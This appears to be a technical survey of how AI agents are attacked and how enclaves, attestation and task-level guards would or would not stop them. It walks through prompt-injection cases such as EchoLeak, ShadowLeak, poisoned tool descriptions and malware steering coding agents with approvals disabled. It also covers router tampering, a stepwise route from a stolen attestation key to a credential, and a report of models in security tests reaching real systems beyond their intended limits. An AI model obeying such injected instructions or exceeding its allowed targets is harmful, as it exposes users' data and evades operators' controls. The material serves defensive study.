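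Database researchers have studied a similar problem, in which several harmless statistical queries together reveal one person's record. Their remedies include auditing the queries and adding noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues doubt that these transfer directly, because a database holds fixed data, whereas an agent gathers material from changing sources and combines it in ordinary language. Labels are also hard to maintain when a model summarizes information or stores it in memory. Dropping a label lets information escape, but keeping every label restricts almost everything the agent writes.

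These controls lack a statement of how much information a task justifies using, in a form that software can check. Without one, a guard has nothing to compare the accumulated disclosures with. Even with a precise statement, some violations would be undetectable from a single run, as the result about purpose rules proves.

The ratings apply only to the 89 sources in the review, which ends in mid-2026. Hossain and colleagues' monitor came later and meets part of this requirement, because it compares a file's whole history with a restriction the user typed. It works only for restrictions its policy can express and tools whose actions it can record, and it does not assess what a reader could infer from several separate messages.

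Trusted hardware could help when a task's actions are spread across organizations. Surapani and colleagues note that tracing, revoking and auditing an agent's authority become harder in that case, because no single party keeps the records. An attested enclave could keep a shared total that no participant could secretly change. The participants would still have to agree on what to count and what limit to set.

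## Which attacks on agents an enclave would have stopped

Bursell starts with administrators who control the machine an agent runs on, while David C starts with strangers who control something the agent reads. The incidents and demonstrations of 2025 and 2026 include both kinds of attack, as well as thefts of agents' tokens in which the thieves never interacted with the agent. Only one of these attacks has been repeated against an enclave, so the difference an enclave would have made to the others has to be judged from how they worked.

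### Instructions in what the agent reads

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed it. The email also covered many everyday office topics, which made Copilot likely to retrieve it whatever the employee asked.

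Copilot then put sensitive data into the web address of an image in its reply, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it requested the image. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim published it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports no evidence that anybody had exploited it.

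In EchoLeak, Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. Ravia argues that Copilot was a confused deputy, because the sender of an outside email had no right to that data and got it through Copilot's access. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak at the start of their survey of TEEs for agents, but a TEE would not have stopped it. Copilot's code was genuine and nobody had tampered with Microsoft's servers, so a key service would have released Copilot's credentials as usual.

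A guard that tracked where data came from could have kept internal data out of any outside address. It would have needed to check Copilot's replies as well as its tool calls, because the browser sent the data out after Copilot had finished. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside email from internal documents in the model's input, though Copilot might then ignore some relevant messages.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews published attacks and grades the evidence for each. In one, ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a user's Gmail and send what it found to an attacker's website. The attack worked every time in repeated tests. The request to the website came from ChatGPT's servers, so the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own machines.

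A tool server can also plant instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads. The security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious description could lead an agent to read private keys and include them in a harmless-looking argument. The tool itself needed no access to the keys because the agent already had it. In one variation, the server shows a harmless description when the user approves the tool and changes it later. Attestation could expose that change if the measurement covered the description, but software could also detect it by comparing hashes of the approved and current descriptions, as Matsuoka recommends. Neither method helps if the description was malicious from the start, though a guard could still refuse to pass secrets from one tool to another.

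### Stolen and exposed tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies use to talk to their customers. It held OAuth tokens for other services, including the companies' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that a thief used those tokens in August 2025 to export large amounts of data. The thief then searched the data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords.

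Larsen later said there were at least 700 victims, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The same article says investigators found that from March to June, an intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft, which owns Drift, kept source code. They also found that the intruder got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens.

The theft did not involve the chatbot. The thief used valid tokens outside it, so a guard inside the chatbot would have had nothing to check. Key release would probably have made the theft harder, because the thief would have found only encrypted tokens outside the enclave.

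How much harder an enclave would have made the theft depends on what else the intruder controlled. An intruder who can edit the key service's policy can add the measurement of their own program, and one who can get code into the next approved release can receive the tokens through that release. This intruder had been able to set up automated workflows in Salesloft's GitHub account. Tokens with narrower permissions would have reduced the loss with or without an enclave. The thief requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query, which a chatbot presumably seldom needs to do.

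The Drift thief was an outsider who had gained an insider's access to the servers, which is close to Bursell's scenario of a dishonest administrator.

Khandavilli's slides for the Confidential Computing Summit open with a different breach, at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and count 770,000 agents as "compromised". *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security company that found the flaw, describes an exposure that its researchers reported and Moltbook closed within hours. Outsiders could read and change everything in the site's database, including 1.5 million API tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (2026) explains that the site's public web code contained a database key, and that Moltbook had not turned on the protections that should have limited what the key could do. The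 Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anybody with an agent's token could also act as that agent.

An enclave around the database would not have stopped it from releasing the tokens, because the requests came through the normal interface and the settings allowed them. Later in the slides, Khandavilli suggests a better remedy, tying each token to a key inside an attested TEE so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. This would have protected the agents' tokens, but outsiders could still have changed posts directly in the database. Ordinary access rules in the database would have prevented both problems without special hardware.

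### Routers that rewrite an agent's instructions

Enclaves are most clearly effective against malicious API routers. A router gives an agent access to several companies' language models through one account. It decrypts everything that passes through, so its operator can read the user's credentials and rewrite the tool calls the model sends back.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code, and two used triggers to evade detection. Seventeen touched AWS credentials the researchers had planted, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. The researchers also set up weakly protected decoys to see who would use them. These recorded 401 coding sessions in which the agent was already running autonomously, so a person would probably not have reviewed a rewritten command before it ran.

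An agent that receives a rewritten tool call may stay within its permissions while carrying out a command the model never produced. A guard on the user's machine would catch some of these commands. But a router can replace a package in an install command with a malicious one that has a similar name, and a guard that checks only the download site would allow it. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, put the part of the router that handles messages inside an AWS Nitro enclave:

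1. A small program on the user's machine checks the enclave's attestation and sends nothing until the check succeeds.
2. The enclave decrypts the request and forwards it, unchanged, to one of the model providers listed in its measured code.
3. It returns the provider's reply unchanged over the encrypted connection.
4. The router's operator still chooses accounts and handles billing, but never receives the readable messages.

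All four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues had described worked against an ordinary router and failed against this one. The protected router added 5.7 milliseconds to small requests, compared with 3.7 for the same software without the enclave. The message-handling code is 851 lines long, so a person could realistically review it. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

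The operator can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which can reveal some of the text. Xie and colleagues also exclude attacks in which the model produces a harmful tool call, so the router would deliver a harmful call caused by prompt injection unchanged. A dishonest operator has little reason to install an enclave, so it protects users only if they refuse to use routers without one.

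A guard on tool calls also would not have stopped attacks using LeftoverLocals, the 2024 vulnerability that exposed conversations through shared GPU memory, because they did not require the victim's agent to make a tool call. An enclave limited to the main processor would not have stopped them either. A TEE that also covered the GPU could have, if it kept other customers' programs from reading the data left in GPU memory.

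### Attacks and accidents with coding agents

In July 2025 an attacker inserted text into the official release of Amazon Q's code editor extension, instructing the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. The attacker had used a token in the project's build settings that had more permissions than it needed. Matsuoka recounts that AWS determined a syntax error had stopped the instruction from running.

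Users had the official release, and attestation would have confirmed that. A customer that accepted only releases it had reviewed might have caught the instruction, but through the review rather than attestation. The agent could have deleted only what its user's permissions allowed. A credential that could not delete backups would have limited the damage, as would a guard requiring approval for deletions. The same controls apply to the AMD speaker's example of an agent that deleted a commercial database with no attacker involved.

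The next month, attackers put malware into packages of Nx, a set of software development tools. The malware collected credentials from developers' machines and published them. It also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and tried to make them search for sensitive files with their approval prompts turned off.

This attacker controlled software on the agent's machine, but an enclave would have helped only partly. Malware outside an enclave could not have read credentials inside it or disabled a guard running there. But it could still have sent the agent a request that looked like the developer's, and the developer's files were outside any enclave. A guard in an enclave might have blocked a search for passwords if its rules covered such searches.

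TEEs also do not confine an agent. Matsuoka describes security evaluations in which models were supposed to attack only practice targets but reached real ones. In one incident, a model published a software package that ran on 15 real systems and allowed credentials to be stolen. Anthropic reported that its models at first treated real targets as simulated because their instructions said they had no internet access. These tests needed a network block to keep the agent from reaching real systems, because an enclave only stops outsiders from accessing what runs inside it.

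The table puts the cases in rough order of how much the hardware would have helped.

| Case | Did the agent stay within its permissions? | Enclave or key release | Task-level guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious API routers | It could, while obeying forged commands | Stops the operator from reading or changing messages | Catches some forged commands |
| Drift token theft | It took no part | Probably makes the theft harder | No effect unless the guard holds the tokens |
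| Nx malware | It used the developer's permissions, with approvals turned off | Protects credentials and a guard, but not the developer's files | Could refuse the search if malware cannot disable it |
| Moltbook database | It took no part | Could make copied tokens useless, but leaves the database open | No effect |
| Malicious tool description | Yes | Detects a later change, as a simple hash would | Could stop secrets from passing between tools |
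| Amazon Q extension | It could have, had the instruction run | No effect without a review of the release | Could require approval for deletions |
| EchoLeak | Yes, in what it read | No effect | Could keep internal data out of outside addresses |
| Escape from a security test | No, but nothing enforced the limit | No effect | Could block contact with real systems |

A collection like this does not show how often attacks happen. Matsuoka likewise warns against treating a successful demonstration as evidence that an attack is common. Liu and colleagues' survey comes closest to measuring a rate. It found that about 2% of the routers sampled inserted malicious code, but the sample came from online marketplaces and public communities and may not resemble the routers that large companies use.

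Counting the rows would not settle the disagreement either. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the malicious tool descriptions were researchers' demonstrations, while the Drift and Nx attackers stole credentials from real victims. This somewhat favors the hardware side. But investigators may recognize stolen tokens more easily than a leak through a permitted action, which can look like normal work in the logs. An administrator who copied a key from memory might leave no trace, and none of these cases involves a cloud provider's own staff.

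### The hijacked agent on a shared supercomputer

EchoLeak is the type of attack that Li and colleagues studied on shared research computers, in which a "hijacked authorized agent" misuses its legitimate access. Their monitoring system, AEGIS, is unrelated to Xie and colleagues' router of the same name.

A hijacked agent passes the cluster's login and file-permission checks because both are based on its user's identity. Neither limits the agent to the one project that the current job involves.

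AEGIS adds that information in a profile of what the job may do. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft it from a description of the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser one. Software on each machine sends a signed report every second, and a central verifier checks each report against the profile.

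The verifier also compares agents with one another, and can raise an alarm if one writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards. This is meant to catch two hijacked agents when one copies sensitive data to a shared folder and the other sends it out, since each may look harmless by itself.

The limits alone caught three of the four attacks, a 75% detection rate. The patterns of known attacks caught the fourth, in which a compromised tool returned hidden instructions. Removing any one of the limits on data volume, the check for sensitive files or the comparison between agents also left three attacks detected, because each mechanism matched one of the attacks. Rules about file locations alone caught none. The 75% therefore reflects how Li and colleagues built the test and is a poor guide to the share of real attacks that such limits would catch.

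The comparison with other defenses used only the same four attacks. Strict sandboxing, file auditing and a network monitor for data leaks each caught two. Software that looked for unusual behavior in one agent at a time caught none, which is some evidence that comparing agents helps. AEGIS raised no false alarms on six harmless workflows, but these contained only 42 actions.

On a real machine, AEGIS detected each of the four attacks after about half a second. By then the attacks had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, and 50 bytes is enough for a password. Three of them had sent as much data as the same kind of attack stole in the separate controlled test, so those thefts had apparently finished before the alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS detects and contains violations but does not prevent the first harmful step. They also write that its guarantee is only as strong as the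 profile, so anything an overly generous profile permits will pass.

### Two meanings of attestation

Li and colleagues call their method "behavioral attestation", but the signed evidence is a record, made by ordinary software, of what the agent did, not a hardware measurement of its code. EchoLeak would not have changed a measurement of Copilot's code. A record of what Copilot did might have revealed the attack, if the record included the address in Copilot's reply and a rule prohibited sending internal data to that address.

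AEGIS assumes that the operating system kernel, the reporting software and the job scheduler have not been compromised, so somebody with full control of a machine could sign a false report that the agent had behaved well. Hardware attestation could address part of this problem. If the kernel and the reporting software ran in a confidential virtual machine, the verifier could check their measurement before relying on their reports.

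Li and colleagues did not build such a system. The agent would have to run in the same virtual machine as the reporting software, because that software can record only the requests that reach its own kernel. The cluster's administrators would still control the central verifier and the profiles, so a user who distrusted the administrators would need attestation for those too.

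## What happens to authorization when the hardware is broken

A key service accepts an attestation report because only genuine, protected hardware should be able to sign one. Researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 that this is not always true. Some attacks required cheap electronics and brief physical access to the server. Others required only control of the host's software, which a cloud provider already has.

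### Attacks with physical access

Four of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. These attacks work because chip makers weakened memory encryption when they moved TEEs from PCs to servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel wanted to encrypt up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. The tradeoff is that the hardware no longer reliably detects when somebody has altered the memory or put old data back.

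WireTap and Battering RAM, both from autumn 2025, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap's researchers told SecurityWeek that they had taken an attestation key from an Intel SGX machine "in fully trusted status". The attack took them no more than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, reached protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. Keysight (2025), which sells electronic test equipment, says the interposers cost $50 to $1,000.

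Chuang and colleagues then attacked servers with current DDR5 memory. They extracted an Intel key from fully updated machines that let them sign false SGX and TDX reports on any computer. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They also presented another computer's genuine NVIDIA attestation as their own, so an unprotected AI workload passed NVIDIA's check. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas an earlier study had estimated about $170,000 for such equipment.

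In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed that an attacker could get a false report without stealing a key. On Intel TDX, they gave a rogue virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the genuine hardware signed a valid report containing that measurement. The parts for the attack cost $159. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

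### Attacks with software alone

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws, most of them in SEV-SNP, that attackers can exploit without physical access to the server.

StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine and recover a private key, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). The attack in Schlüter, Wech and Shinde's *FABRICKED* (2026) could read and change a victim's memory and forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware reports that it succeeded every time. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde show in *BREAKFAST* (2026) that a hypervisor can make the chip's security processor write values the attacker chose. They call this a confused deputy attack, the same kind of problem that Hardy found in a compiler.

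In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They call the final step of the attack BadFuse. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack that could forge attestation reports, which the ETH Zurich team behind Fabricked disclosed in November. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, which exposes data but does not forge reports.

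Intel's TDX had software flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that Google carried out with Intel's help. The review found one flaw that let the host fully compromise a protected virtual machine and four that leaked memory from the software that manages TDX. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

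| Attack | Products | What the attacker needs | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access; up to $1,000 | Outside the protection offered |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access; under €50 | Outside the threat model; Intel suggests a stronger memory mode on newer chips |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Intel and AMD plan no fix |
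| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software; $159 | Outside the threat model |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host | Medium severity; updates from July 2025 |
| Google's review (2026) | Intel TDX | Control of the hypervisor | Intel fixed all five flaws |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | AMD issued updates |
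| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | AMD sees no need for action |
| Mior and Skyfall (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor, and for Mior also the BIOS | Fixes from August 2026 |

Fixes can take months to reach a server. The Hacker News reported in November that AMD's first fixes for Mior and Skyfall were dated August 12, but that AMD would not send server makers the remaining Mior firmware until December.

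### From a false report to a real credential

Suppose the key service for the invoice agent releases a mail token to any genuine Intel machine that presents the approved measurement. A stolen attestation key would defeat it as follows:

1. The attacker takes the key from a server of their own. It does not have to be the server that runs the agent.
2. They write a report containing the approved agent's measurement and a public key they control, and sign it.
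3. The key service finds that the signature, the certificates and the measurement are all valid. It encrypts the mail token for the attacker's public key.
4. The attacker decrypts the token on an ordinary computer and uses it to call the mail service directly, with no guard in between.

Chuang and colleagues tested blockchain and GPU services, not agents, so applying this to an agent is an inference. But they obtained secrets in much the same way from BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum.

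Forough and colleagues describe attestation as a basis for releasing secrets, authorizing tool access and accepting work from other agents. An attacker with a stolen key could use a false identity to obtain secrets, gain access to tools and pass work to other agents. In the reimbursement example, the Insurance Agent might accept a claim from a program posing as the Hospital Agent. An auditor might accept a signed record from a guard that never ran.

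A broken enclave does more damage when many enclaves share one secret. On Secret Network, every validator's enclave holds the same master key, so when Chuang and colleagues broke into the enclave on one node, they could obtain the key that protects the whole network. An operator who gave each agent its own token would lose less in a comparable attack.

Some attacks can read or change a protected machine's memory but can't forge an attestation report. They expose the tokens on that machine and might let the host switch off the machine's guard, but they don't let the attacker impersonate other machines.

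An attacker who reads the invoice agent's prompt and working memory may learn the suppliers' names and prices, but the mail service won't accept these as credentials. The leak might help the attacker write a better prompt injection, but it grants authority directly only if the prompt contains a password. A false attestation may give the attacker permission to send mail without revealing any private text. A company can cancel a stolen token, but it can't undo the disclosure of private information.

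AMD's *TDXRay* discusses research software that uses side channels to let a host trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine accesses. These traces mainly threaten confidentiality, but if they reveal a signing key, the attacker also gains that key's authority. AMD says the techniques are already known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and recommends that programmers follow existing practices for writing code that resists them.

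### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD usually patch flaws that a host can exploit through software, but say that physical attacks are outside the protection they offer. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against somebody with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It says it published these limits in 2021, and does not plan to list the physical attacks WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm also excludes physical attacks from the protection its CCA design offers.

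De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. The DDRop attack requires brief physical access to the server once, after which the attacker can do everything remotely. The person with access might be a technician, someone who handled the server before delivery, or an official with the legal power to demand access. Chuang and colleagues add that many blockchain services accept a server from anywhere as long as it presents a valid attestation. The machine may therefore belong to the operator whom the users distrust.

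Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different customers. A company that rents from a large cloud provider may mostly fear a remote administrator, and can reasonably accept Intel's limits if it keeps its software up to date. The user of a chatbot that a stranger runs on their own server has no such reassurance, because an ordinary attestation report does not show who physically controls the hardware. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in their OpenClaw test by using AWS, since the chatbot's developer does not have access to AWS's buildings.

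The physical attacks also weaken Khandavilli's argument that researchers publish hardware flaws and makers then patch them. Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption of existing chips, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The stronger mode that Intel recommends against Battering RAM stops DDRop from reading another customer's virtual machine, but it doesn't stop DDRop from giving the attacker's own machine a false measurement, which is what the attacker needs to obtain credentials.

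### Ways to limit the damage

A verifier can require evidence of where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) combines a TDX report with one from a security module certified by the cloud provider, and the verifier checks that both describe the same machine. An attacker with a stolen Intel key and a home server would lack the provider's certificate, and could not borrow a report from a real cloud server because its measurements would not match.

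This design has two independent roots of trust, Intel and the cloud provider. It treats the data center as trusted because it assumes the provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering. It therefore helps against an unknown operator but not against a rogue technician. Rezabek and colleagues built it for TDX, and SEV-SNP does not yet supply all the measurements the design needs.

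Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only specific processors that the verifier knows are in secure places, which would make a key from any other processor useless. Requiring reports from both an Intel and an AMD machine might help less than it seems to, because the same inexpensive equipment worked against both makers' products.

Revocation works best against ordinary software flaws. Attestation reports include version numbers for the platform's trusted software, so once the maker has fixed a flaw, a key service can refuse machines that still run the old version. AMD tried to ensure that old firmware could not lie about its version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and computes a chain of hashes:

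sᵢ₋₁ = Hash(sᵢ).

Firmware version v receives a signing key that depends on a secret sᵥ, and hashing sᵥ gives the secret for the previous version. Reversing the hash is infeasible, so an attacker who breaks version 3 can compute the keys for versions 2 and 1 but not for version 4.

BadFuse reveals s₂₅₅, from which an attacker can compute the key for every version. Requiring the newest firmware doesn't protect a customer, because the attacker can sign a false report that lists that version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack first exploits an older flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This answer is not very convincing, because AMD designed the chain of hashes to keep flaws in old firmware from endangering newer versions. Until there is a fix, a cautious key service could refuse Milan processors or accept only those it knows are in trusted hands.

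A mail service can also cancel a token without waiting for a hardware fix, but someone has to notice the theft first. In one DDRop experiment, the attacker copied a virtual machine's private memory and then restored everything, so the victim kept running with a normal attestation status.

The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends short-lived credentials, but these help much less once an attacker can forge attestation, because the attacker can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. Short lifetimes still limit how long the attacker keeps access after the key service stops accepting the forged attestation.

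Limits enforced by the receiving service still hold when the enclave is broken, unlike limits that only the enclave enforces. If the agent's bank lets its token spend no more than $500 a day, that limit also applies to an attacker who got the token with a false attestation report. The bank may not be able to judge whether a payment suits the user's task, so the limit doesn't replace a guard. But it is probably the most dependable safeguard here, and it works equally well against prompt injection.

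### Limits of an enclave that works

#### Restoring old records

A host needs no hardware flaw to restore an old copy of a guard's records, as in Dongol's password example. Suppose a guard in an enclave may approve $500 of payments a day and saves its running total in an encrypted file on the host's disk:

1. In the morning, the guard saves a total of $0.
2. The agent pays out $450, and the guard saves the new total.
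3. The host restarts the enclave and supplies the morning's file.
4. The file decrypts correctly, so the guard believes nothing has been spent and approves another $450.

After n restarts, the day's payments could reach (n + 1) × $500, even though the guard applied its rule correctly every time. The host would still need a way to make the agent keep paying, such as a planted instruction. The attack would therefore combine control of the host with manipulation of the agent, two threats that the rest of the debate tends to treat separately.

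The host could use the same trick to get the invoice leak past a guard that tracks lineage, by restoring a record from before the agent copied the raw rows into report.csv.

Running two copies of a guard would have a similar effect, because each could approve the full daily amount. Swidowski and colleagues note that when TDX moves a virtual machine between servers, only one copy may run at a time. For saved files, a designer can use a counter that only goes up, as Matetic and colleagues suggested for logs, or keep the total with an independent service. A bank that counts the payments itself avoids the problem.

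DDRop extends this problem to records that never leave memory. It can suppress a write, so the processor later reads the old value as if it were current. In principle, an attacker could use this to keep a spending total at $0 while the guard is running. They would have to find the right write to suppress, and the researchers did not try this on a guard.

#### Switching the guard off

Intel's security objectives for TDX exclude availability, since the host can always switch the machine off. Whether an outage affects authorization depends on what the rest of the system does without the guard. If only the guard holds the mail token, switching it off stops the mail. If an operator has set up a second route that bypasses the guard so that work can continue, the host can remove the guard's restrictions by switching it off.

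A host can also block selected messages. If a user withdraws a permission, the host could stop the withdrawal from reaching the guard, which would keep approving calls under the old rules. Forough and colleagues list freshness as a separate security goal, meaning that evidence and delegated permissions are current. A guard could require new confirmation of a permission before each important action and refuse the action if none arrives.

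#### Measuring code that already has a flaw

A guard with a bug can pass attestation, and so can a flawed version of the software that creates TEEs. In the version of TDX that Google reviewed, the management software had 34,862 more lines of code than the original, mostly to support new features. The serious flaw was in Intel's official production release, so a customer who checked that version's measurement would have found that it matched the one Intel had published.
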